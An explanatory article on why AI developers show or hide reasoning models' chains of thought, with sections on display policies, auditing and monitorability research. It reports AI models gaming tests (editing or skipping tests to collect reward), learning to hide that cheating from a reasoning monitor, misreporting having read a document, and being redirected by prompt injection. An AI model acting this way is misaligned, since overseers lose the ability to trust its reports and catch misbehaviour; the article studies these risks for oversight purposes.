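# Visible chain of thought: why developers show or hide a model's reasoning, and what the text reveals

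## What a reasoning model writes before it answers, and what users are shown

A large language model is a program that continues text. A reasoning model is one that a developer has trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), to write a long text called a chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought contains trial calculations, checks, abandoned approaches and remarks about the user, and on a hard problem it can be many times longer than the answer.

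Developers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning users should see. Some return the raw reasoning, which is the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it. Others return a reasoning summary, a shorter description of the raw reasoning that is often written by a second model. Others return neither unless a customer asks. Raw reasoning that the developer keeps but the user cannot read is called hidden reasoning. Most of the largest developers now hide their models' raw reasoning.

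### How the working text comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Qwen models, shows such a stream arriving as "Hmm", then a comma, then "the user". The model cannot change earlier tokens, so it can only correct itself by writing more text.

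A model generates each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do for any single token. If it must answer at once, it has to solve the whole problem in very few passes. Writing a thousand tokens of intermediate steps gives it a thousand more passes before the answer. The steps also serve as working memory, because each pass takes all the earlier tokens as input.

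Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and that remainder until nothing is left over:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21

The second line needs the 147 from the first. A model that has written "147" can read it off the page. A model answering immediately would have to work out 147 and then 21 in its internal activity, with nowhere to put either. (Whether the written steps are the ones that in fact produced the answer is a separate question, and a harder one.)

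In symbols, with q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r), summed over every r the model might write.

Training can make a right answer more likely either by improving how the model gets from its reasoning to an answer or by making useful reasoning more likely.

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training software checks each answer against the correct one. The software rewards attempts that end correctly by adjusting the model so that the tokens in those attempts become more probable. It doesn't reward length itself, but on hard problems, attempts that include a check, or a second approach after the first has failed, tend to succeed more often. Training therefore makes such passages more common, and the text gets longer.

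OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one failed (quoted in Willison, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, 2024). Its performance rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Anthropic measured the effect of longer reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens allowed, so each doubling of the allowance produced roughly the same gain.

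Rewarding a model for correct answers does little to make its reasoning read as if it were written for the user. In samples from Alibaba Cloud, a Qwen model asked "Who are you" first writes that the user is asking who it is, then lists the facts to include, settles on a friendly tone and plans a final check for omissions. In one run it also plans to "subtly plant seeds in my answer to encourage further questions". The reply is cheerful and ends with a question, but the plan appears only in the reasoning. Another run used 360 tokens for the reasoning and reply together.

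### One request through Anthropic's interface

The divisor problem is the worked example in *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for programmers who build on its Claude models. The programmer's software sends the question to Claude Opus 5.5, limits the reasoning and answer to a combined 16,000 tokens, and sets the "display" option to "summarized".

The model writes its raw reasoning on the server, and no display setting returns that text. A different model condenses it, and the summary streams to the customer as it is ready. The model that solved the problem never receives the summary, so it doesn't affect the answer. Here the summary is five short lines: a note to use Euclid's algorithm, the three divisions, and the result. The answer follows, with a heading and an explanation. In a second sample of the same request, the summary instead begins with a full sentence about needing to find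 the divisor.

The response also carries a field called "signature", a long string that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the user asks a follow-up question, the programmer's software can send this string back with the earlier conversation. Anthropic's server then decrypts the string and restores the original reasoning to the model's input, so the customer's machine handles the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The server can also use the signature to verify that Claude generated the block.

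Opus 5.5 sets "display" to "omitted" by default, so if the programmer had not changed it, the summary would have been missing too. The response would still have included the same block, with the encrypted copy and an empty text field. Anthropic says the main benefit is speed, because the answer starts to stream sooner.

Customers pay the output rate for every token of raw reasoning, whether they receive a summary of it or nothing, so the number of billed tokens does not match the text on the screen. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a usage field that shows how many of the billed tokens were reasoning, which lets customers check the amount of reasoning but not its content. On recent models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the conversation by default, and customers pay for it again as input.

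Opus 5.5 rejects any request to switch off its reasoning. If a user asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, Anthropic's system may refuse under the category "reasoning_extraction".

### The display choices, and who reads what

The divisor request shows two of the choices open to a developer, a summary and nothing. There are three others.

A developer can show the raw text of the chain of thought, as DeepSeek does by returning it in a field beside the answer. In a sample from DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the field contains a remark that the model needs the date first and then the forecast.

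A developer can show the raw reasoning with parts removed. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the reasoning touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons or child safety and the potential for harm was high, Anthropic encrypted the relevant part and showed users a notice instead. The model could still use the encrypted part to work towards a harmless answer.

Another option is to show short progress updates, which matter mostly for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching files or running code. Several recent Claude models can write a note before an action for whoever is watching. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that a login bug comes from an expired token and names the file it is about to edit. A setting still in beta returns these notes and leaves the reasoning blank. Even with this setting, the customer reads a summary of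 the note, while the model gets the full note back on the next turn.

Many summaries sound like raw reasoning, so readers need to take care with them. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" is in the first person, and its speaker considers adding "just a hint of that charm" to the answer. The sample in *Reasoning*, the guide to the Grok models from SpaceXSI (better known as xAI), works through a falling projectile and includes the line "Yes, that makes sense" near the end. Nothing in the wording shows that this is a summary. A summariser can also filter what users see. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), ChatGPT's summariser model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content from the display.

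These choices affect three kinds of reader differently. Users see whatever the display allows. The developer's own monitors, the staff and software that search reasoning for signs of misuse or misbehaviour, can read the raw text under every setting because it is generated on the developer's servers. A display policy could still affect them indirectly if it changed how the developer trains the text, which is one reason developers give for hiding it. Outside researchers are in the weakest position, because the public interface shows them only what any customer sees. When a model's reasoning is hidden, they have to study a second model's account of it unless the developer grants them special access.

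Open-weight models are the exception. Because the developer publishes the model itself, anyone who runs it on their own machine can read all of its raw reasoning. OpenAI released such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. It described their raw reasoning as material for analysis and safety research by the programmers who run and build on the models, and advised them to show end users a summary instead of the raw text.

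### Who has shown what since 2024

OpenAI set the first pattern for what users see when it released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Programmers paid for the reasoning but could not see it, while ChatGPT users saw a summary. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the reasoning fit for monitoring. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called hiding the reasoning "a big step backwards" for people who need to know how a model handled their prompt.

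By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone read the full reasoning of R1, which it released in January 2025. DeepSeek told programmers that they could "view, display, and distill" the text, where "distill" means to train other models on it. In February OpenAI gave users fuller summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, but still not the raw text. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible. Anthropic labelled the feature a research preview and said it would weigh the benefits and drawbacks again for later models.

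Anthropic replaced its raw display with summaries when it released the Claude 4 models in May 2025. Google, which had also let users read raw reasoning early that year, switched to summaries later that year. OpenAI continued to show users only summaries of the reasoning from o3 and o4-mini, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.

Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, programmers who turned reasoning on got a summary by default, with more detail in its first few lines. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the reasoning field is empty unless the programmer asks for a summary. Anthropic moved from raw text to summaries to an empty default in under two years, and it no longer offers raw text.

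The other developers' current defaults follow two approaches. Google returns summaries only when a programmer requests them, and sends back encrypted "thought signatures" that serve the same purpose as Anthropic's. Meta's recommended set-up for its Muse Spark model requests both a summary and the encrypted reasoning. Without the encrypted copy, the model starts its reasoning from scratch at each turn. In contrast, Qwen's *Thinking* describes readable reasoning text that arrives before the answer, which DeepSeek's interface also provides.

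| Developer | Model and date of guide | What a programmer gets by default | What a programmer can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Encrypted copy, no readable text | Summary, or progress updates alone |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | No readable text; encrypted copy if OpenAI does not store the response | Summary |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Encrypted signatures, no readable text | Summary |
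| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Grok 4.7, November 2026 | Summary and encrypted copy | No raw-text option listed |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | No encrypted copy; no stated default for summaries | Summary and encrypted copy |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | Full reasoning text | No reasoning at all |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5, April 2026 | Full reasoning text | No reasoning at all |

All five companies in the upper rows charge for the reasoning they withhold. Google says its price is based on the full thoughts, although the interface returns only a summary. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) states that Meta bills reasoning tokens as output.

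The table covers what programmers receive. Whoever builds a product then decides how much of that its users see. For instance, de Paola and colleagues describe how the coding tool OpenCode displays what it receives from Muse Spark as a dimmed block marked "Thought". Another product could receive the same response and show only the answer.

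## The case for showing users the reasoning

When Anthropic let people read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in February 2025, it gave trust, alignment and interest as its reasons. On trust, it argued that seeing the reasoning makes the model's answers easier to understand and check, and may help users get better ones. On alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developer's, it cited its own safety research, which had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its reply to look for deception. It also said the reasoning is often fascinating to read. Some of its researchers with a background in mathematics or physics found it eerily close to how they work through hard problems.

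Five months earlier, Willison had objected as a customer when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. He builds software on these models, and he was paying for text he couldn't read.

By 2026, complaints about hidden reasoning focused on agents. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, described opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a 600-character signature. The "thinking" that Claude Code can show on screen is a summary, and he advised readers to know that before they promise anyone an audit trail. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objected that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He argued that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets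 a bad run continue for longer.

### What developers said when Google withdrew it

In May 2025 Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for programmers trying out Gemini models. The change is a useful test of the raw text's value because programmers had used it for real work before losing it. Users complained in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Massive Regression*, whose opening post drew 107 likes.

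Most of the posters used the reasoning to debug their own prompts. They read the first paragraphs to see whether the model had understood the request, and if it hadn't, they stopped the model and reworded the prompt. Several said the reasoning showed them context they had forgotten to supply, which the final answer seldom mentioned. Others were tuning agents or checking that the model followed a long set of standing instructions. They found the new summaries empty, with lines like "I'm now analysing the request". One poster in *Massive Regression* said the summaries were often plainly wrong, because the smaller model that wrote them misread the larger model's reasoning.

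VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* presented the complaint to business readers. It described a company's technology chief as having to choose between a stronger model that hides its reasoning and a more open one, such as DeepSeek's R1.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, conceded much of this. In his reply in *Massive Regression*, he wrote that the value of raw reasoning "is clear" and that Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He could imagine it becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more within their reasoning. But he defended summaries in the consumer app, where very few people read the raw text, and pointed out that the change was cosmetic because the model still reasoned in full. In the same discussion, a second product manager promised earlier notice of changes and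 better summaries, but not the raw text. Sixteen months later, Google's guide for programmers still offered only summaries.

The thread is a poor guide to how many users care, since people who didn't mind had no reason to post. Some complaints were also mixed with anger at a new version of the model released the same month. But the thread gives specific evidence of what raw text is useful for, and Google's own staff accepted it.

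### Checking an answer

A reader can often check an answer without seeing any reasoning. Anyone can confirm that 21 divides both 1071 and 462, and the three divisions in the summary of that problem let a reader confirm that no larger number does. When the steps matter, a summary that includes them is enough, and so is an answer that shows its working.

Raw reasoning is useful when the answer misdescribes the work behind it. One poster in *Massive Regression* had seen Gemini fail to process a document and then write as if it had found the document. Others valued the reasoning for its bluntness. In it, the model would note that the user was clearly wrong and plan to stay polite, then leave the error out of its reply. A summary could report either fact, but users can't tell when it has left one out.

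How much a reader gains is less certain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a study in which Algaba and colleagues gave readers increasing amounts of a model's output and asked them to predict whether the answer was correct. The extra value of summaries and fuller reasoning changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could also see the prompt. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that ordinary users gain much. He told VentureBeat that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and that most people can make nothing of such text. A summary is easier to follow, he said, in the way that a teacher's tidy solution is easier to follow than the false starts behind it. That also goes for people who read the reasoning to learn from it. (Experiments on human readers come later.)

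### Finding where a task went wrong

In an invented example, a company's website logs customers out after an hour, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The cause is a line in a settings file that ends every session after 60 minutes. The agent opens the login code, adds a call that renews the customer's login token, runs the tests, which pass, and reports the bug fixed. It never opens the settings file. It had written in its raw reasoning that the settings probably kept the standard 24-hour limit, so there was no need to look. The summary of its reasoning reads: "Found that the login code never renews tokens and planned a fix."

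| What the user wants to know | Raw text | Summary | Action log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files did the agent open and change? | Those the model happened to mention | The login code | All of them, in order |
| Did the tests pass? | The model wrote that they did | Nothing on this | Yes, with the test output |
| Where did the run leave the right path? | At the guess about the settings | No sign of it | The settings file is missing from the log, which helps only a user who already suspects it |
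| What false belief lay behind the mistake? | That sessions last 24 hours | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Did the model think of the right file? | Yes, and skipped it | No sign of it | No way to tell |
| What should the next instruction be? | "Check the session limit in the settings" | "The bug is still there" | "Look beyond the login code" |

A more careful summary would have kept the guess and been nearly as useful as the raw text. But the summariser has to choose which details to keep before anyone knows that the run has failed.

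Studies of real agents support this division of labour. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked individual claims in coding agents' raw reasoning and confirmed that false ones affected the code the agents produced. Such claims show what the agent misunderstood about the task. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses action logs to locate the point where failed and successful runs diverge, but it doesn't explain exactly why a particular run failed. Logs can also mislead. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that agents often retrieve the relevant information but fail to turn it into the right action, so a log entry showing that an agent opened the right file doesn't prove that the file affected what it did.

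A similar dispute arose over Claude Code in spring 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis found that from late February the agent had moved from reading several files before an edit to editing straight away, and linked this change to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that part of the analysis was probably a misreading. Claude Code had stopped displaying the reasoning, so the saved transcripts no longer included it, although the model still produced it. He also confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort level in early March.

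Later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* called that lower default the wrong trade-off and announced its reversal. It also disclosed a bug, introduced on 26 March, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its edits. Users had been right that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell whether the model was reasoning less or its reasoning was just missing from their files. Raw text would have settled that question, but it might not have exposed the bug. Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the cause, partly because a change in how it displayed reasoning had masked the fault in most sessions.

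Some users want to step in while the agent is still running. One programmer who replied to bcherny stops Claude whenever its reasoning heads in the wrong direction. Another has software that interrupts Claude when the word "pragmatic" appears, which in that programmer's experience signals a shortcut, and tells it to do the correct fix. A third objected that Claude often writes off-track nonsense and then takes the right action anyway, in which case stopping it wastes a good run. Claude had by then been returning summaries for almost a year, so the first two were most likely acting on summary text. This is decent evidence that a summary is enough for this purpose if it arrives promptly and keeps some of the original wording.

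### Noticing planted instructions

An agent that reads web pages or email may encounter instructions written by an attacker, such as an order to send the user's files to some address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of McCanna's post, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, refuses to use models with hidden reasoning partly because an attacker's instruction could redirect the reasoning without any sign of it appearing in the summary or the answer.

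Some evidence supports this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning for safety, reports that models that fall for such attacks often make this explicit in their reasoning. A user who saw that passage would be warned before the agent acted. A summary might include the warning too, but relying on one here is risky, because the only trace may be a single sentence in thousands and the summariser is itself a language model reading text that the attacker has influenced.

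Still, few people will read every line an agent writes. The action log protects users more reliably. If the agent's tools run on the user's machine, a command to send a file has to arrive there in readable form, and the user's software can ask for permission before running it. If the tools run on the developer's servers, the user sees only what the developer chooses to log. The developer's monitors can search the raw reasoning in either case, so access to it matters most to users who don't want to rely on the developer to catch problems.

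### Auditing a decision, and auditing the bill

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen applications and turns someone down. An auditor would want the application as the model received it, the instructions, the model version, the answer and the reasoning behind it. McCanna's complaint applies fully to the reasoning, because a summary is a second model's account, written after the fact, that no one outside the developer can compare with the original.

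Raw reasoning that named the applicant's religion as a reason for refusal would give the auditor strong evidence of a serious problem. But Anthropic reported in the same February 2025 post that models very often act on factors they leave out of their reasoning, so religion could have affected the decision even if the text didn't mention it. To rule that out, the auditor would have to run the application again with only the religion changed and see whether the answer changes, which doesn't require the reasoning text.

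An audit also needs only an intact record and someone with the right to read it, so the user doesn't have to see anything at the time. Anthropic's customers already hold the record in the encrypted signature, but only Anthropic has the key. Some customers have been able to request the full text. Amazon's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on the company's Bedrock cloud service, told customers who wanted it from Claude 4 models to contact their account team, and McCanna read the 2026 rules as requiring an enterprise agreement. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for graduated access of this kind, in which businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decisions they can audit.

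The argument from payment contains two claims. The first is a view about fair dealing, that customers own, or ought to own, whatever they pay for by the token. A developer can reply that it sells answers and uses tokens to meter the cost of producing them. The second, which researchers have tested, is that nobody can check a bill for text they can't see. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that a trusted third party audit the hidden tokens, and its method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%. *Token Inflation* (2026) then showed how a dishonest provider could defeat such checks. Simple strategies raised the reported count by up to 1,469% on average under CoIn's conditions, and by 50.85% even when the user could read the full reasoning.

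Showing the raw text therefore limits overcharging but doesn't prevent it, and showing a summary doesn't limit it at all. One reason, noted in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), is that a provider can pad the reasoning with low-effort text and bill for it even when the user can read it. These works measure what a dishonest provider could do, but they don't show that any provider has done it.

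### Letting outsiders study the model

Anthropic's staff can read a model's reasoning without displaying it publicly, so Anthropic's alignment argument supports public display only if outsiders need to check the developer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that researchers have already used reasoning text to find early signs of models pretending to hold goals that people would approve of, and cases where a safety test didn't resemble real use. Outsiders who receive only summaries can't repeat that work or, as Asimov's Addendum points out, measure how well the summaries match the originals. They need the raw text, though the developer could share it with them by agreement instead of making it public.

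Researchers can have full access to a model's reasoning and internal activity and still not find what they are looking for. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports two case studies across three open-weight models. In one, on reasoning about security flaws, even a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In the other, the prompt contained a hint from an authority. A monitor could identify which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact cause.

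### Anthropic's own objections, and the open-weight reply

Anthropic's post announcing Claude's visible reasoning also listed possible drawbacks. Half-formed or mistaken ideas, and a voice more detached than Claude's usual one, might put readers off. The text might not reflect what drove the answer. People trying to get past Claude's safeguards might study the reasoning to build better attacks. Anthropic also suggested, "much more speculatively", that if a model learned in training that its thoughts would be displayed, it might start to think less predictably or hide some of them. Anthropic expected the security concerns to grow as models became more capable.

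Supporters of showing the reasoning can point out that anyone can already read raw reasoning from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. This is a good answer to the worry that the text will confuse readers, since R1's visible reasoning became a hugely popular feature, according to Asimov's Addendum. Researchers can also study this reasoning, although what they learn about DeepSeek's models may not hold for Claude or GPT.

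The argument is weaker against the worry about attackers. Someone trying to get past Claude's safeguards would learn most from how Claude weighs a suspicious request, and another model's reasoning is a poor substitute for that. The argument also does not address Anthropic's speculative worry, which is about how training affects the text when a developer knows the public will read it.

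## The case for hiding the reasoning so that it stays candid

Anthropic offered its worry about training as speculation, but OpenAI had based a policy on a similar worry five months earlier. In its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought", OpenAI argues that a model's reasoning is most useful for oversight if nobody trains it to look good, and that users should not see the resulting text.

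### The argument step by step

The passage packs several claims into a few sentences:

1. A developer can look for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's example was signs that a model is manipulating the user.
2. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that led to the answer, and legible, meaning that a reader can follow it.
3. The model must also be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form". The developer therefore cannot train the reasoning to follow company policy or to please users.
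4. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that the developer would not accept in an answer.
5. OpenAI does not want users to see such text directly.
6. It therefore keeps the raw reasoning for monitoring and shows users a summary.

OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave this argument relative to its other two reasons, user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages, and to make up for some of them, it taught the model to include in its answer any useful ideas from the reasoning.

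The argument assumes, as OpenAI openly stated, that the reasoning is faithful and legible. It is also in tension with the safety section of the same announcement, where OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about safety rules but never scored the reasoning for obeying them. Even so, teaching a model how to reason about rules affects what it writes, and OpenAI researchers later listed training on example reasoning as one way a developer might make the text less useful to monitors.

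*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, provides good evidence that reasoning helps a monitor. During training, an OpenAI reasoning model more capable than o1 found two ways to collect the reward on coding tasks without doing the work. It could exit before all the tests had run, or cause them to be skipped. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, check the attempts for cheating, with and without the reasoning.

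| | GPT-4o saw actions and outputs only | GPT-4o also saw the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 95% |
| Alarms that matched one of the two cheats | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates both monitors' performance, because GPT-4o was monitoring for any kind of cheating and some of its other alarms were probably correct. The model often wrote openly about its plans, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

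### What untrained reasoning can contain

Baker and colleagues point out that a reasoning model asked for help making a dangerous chemical may write down details about the substance before it decides to refuse. That reasoning is unsafe to show, even though the refusal is safe. A developer that wants to display the reasoning can cut the passage, have another model rewrite it, or train the model not to write it. OpenAI's argument is only against the last option. Anthropic cut dangerous passages from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning by encrypting them.

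It is hard to say how much harmful text users would see if developers showed the raw reasoning. OpenAI reported in the o1 announcement that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a difficult set of harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. Those figures are for the answers, and OpenAI gave none for the reasoning.

Willison read this concern about content as OpenAI's only safety reason. On his reading, the company wanted the model to work through its rules without exposing intermediate steps that break them. That is a reason to filter the text, and a filter can leave most of the reasoning visible.

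For the same reason, OpenAI advises developers who build products on gpt-oss not to show its raw reasoning to end users. OpenAI warned that the reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal information the developer meant to keep private, such as instructions to the model. For example, if a shop tells its assistant never to mention a competitor, the reasoning could reveal that rule to a customer.

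The gpt-oss guidance does not mention keeping the reasoning candid, and most of these builders don't need to hide it for that purpose. They run a finished model, so showing its reasoning to customers doesn't change how the model writes unless they train it further. Their reason for hiding it is that it may contain unsafe or private content. OpenAI also designed the gpt-oss interface so that a response can include both a summary for the user and the raw reasoning for researchers.

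### Showing the text without training on it

The main objection to OpenAI's argument is that showing the reasoning and training on it are separate decisions. A developer can publish the raw reasoning and still refuse to train on anyone's reaction to it. Anthropic came close to doing this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It left the displayed reasoning out of the training that gives Claude its usual manner, which is why the reasoning has the detached voice Anthropic had warned about.

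The objection is logically correct, because displaying the reasoning does not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's conclusion follows only if a developer that shows the reasoning will eventually want to improve how it looks. The argument is therefore a prediction about companies, and its strength depends on how displaying the reasoning could lead to training.

Usage policies are the most direct reason that showing a model's reasoning could lead a developer to train it. Baker and colleagues list "Showing CoTs to users" first among the incentives to train reasoning, because displayed text has to comply with those policies. They recommend meeting that requirement with a filter or a summary, but a filter is one more system to run and can make mistakes. Training the model to write acceptable reasoning may look simpler.

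User ratings can also put training pressure on the reasoning, though less obviously. Chat products sometimes show two responses and ask which is better. If the reasoning is visible, a user may prefer the response with the more pleasant reasoning, and training on that choice rewards the model for writing it. Baker and colleagues note that this can happen even when users see only a summary, as long as the summary affects their choice. Showing a summary instead of the raw text therefore reduces this pressure without eliminating it. They raised this as a possibility and did not test it.

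Public embarrassment could have the same effect without any ratings. A screenshot of a model calling its user foolish, or considering a dishonest answer, could give a company a reason to stop the model from writing such things. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* similarly argues that demands from customers and regulators may lead developers to train away reasoning that appears harmful. This is plausible, since companies already train answers for the same reasons, but it is an inference from incentives. No developer has reported training its model's reasoning because of a public complaint.

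Published reasoning can also end up in the training data of later models. People tend to repost reasoning they find impressive, funny or alarming, so a later model would learn from an odd selection of it. There is better evidence that something similar happens inside companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, says in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood thinks a new model could inherit hard-to-monitor reasoning this way. A reader commented under the review that even good examples might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. Neither version has been measured, and hiding reasoning from the public would not prevent the one inside companies.

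There is little direct evidence that displaying a model's reasoning leads a developer to train it, but much better evidence about what happens to the reasoning when a developer does train it, deliberately or by mistake.

### Penalising "bad thoughts"

Baker and colleagues tested this with a less capable model than the one in their monitoring study. They gave it small programs in which some tests failed and rewarded it when every test passed. They told the model not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, but it let them check the model's behaviour without relying on what the model wrote.

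In the ordinary training run, the model soon learned to edit the tests and wrote about it in its reasoning. By halfway through the run, GPT-4o could identify almost every cheating attempt from the reasoning alone. In one sample, the model wrote that it would add a function to skip all the tests, then added it.

In the second run, the researchers changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests and also produce reasoning that GPT-4o did not flag. The model solved more problems honestly than in the ordinary run and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o now caught almost none of it.

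OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes a sample of the new reasoning. The text discusses which part of the program might be raising a counter too early, goes through a few possible fixes, and mentions near the end that the test could be adapted. The model then removes the check from the test. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably take it for an ordinary attempt to fix a bug.

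The researchers also tried using GPT-4o as a filter, giving each model up to 32 attempts and keeping the first that GPT-4o accepted. Early in training, the model under pressure produced more honest solutions than the ordinary one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly, while the ordinary model's share stayed low.

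A developer that could see this turning point might stop in time and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had set up tasks where they could detect cheating by other means. On harder and more varied work, a developer usually has no such check, and a drop in alarms looks the same whether the model has stopped cheating or stopped writing about it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against strong training pressure on reasoning, even if the model ends up somewhat less capable. They call this loss of capability a "monitorability tax", where monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing.

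The experiment is a limited guide to what showing the reasoning to users would do. The penalty applied to every attempt and targeted one subject, which puts far stronger pressure on the model than user ratings are likely to. The cheating was also so simple that the model hardly needed to plan it in writing. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheating to be harder without open reasoning, at least for current models.

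### An accidental penalty at Google

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, Dragan and Popa described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. They gave it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

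As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start, mentioning 89 in its reasoning and leaving out 11. If shortcuts rose in line with the 26% figure, a similar batch at the end would contain 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. The number it mentioned fell by about a tenth while the number it left out quadrupled, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. These numbers are only illustrative because the 26% is an indirect measure of shortcuts.

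In a similar run after Google stopped the training system from seeing the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed at about the same level throughout. That makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change, rather than the model just becoming terser as training went on. This is still a single small run, but it agrees with the OpenAI experiment, and the penalty here arose by mistake.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

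In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a mistake of this kind in training models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Part of their training used graders, language models that read an attempt and score it. Some graders had received the chain of thought along with the rest of the attempt. This affected under 3.8% of samples, and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem by building software to detect it and checking past training runs.

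OpenAI then looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed when their prompts differed slightly. A monitorability score from the research that accompanied OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and got a similar score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

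Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account and mostly agreed with it. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood's reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It rules out a large effect, but both tests could have missed a small one.

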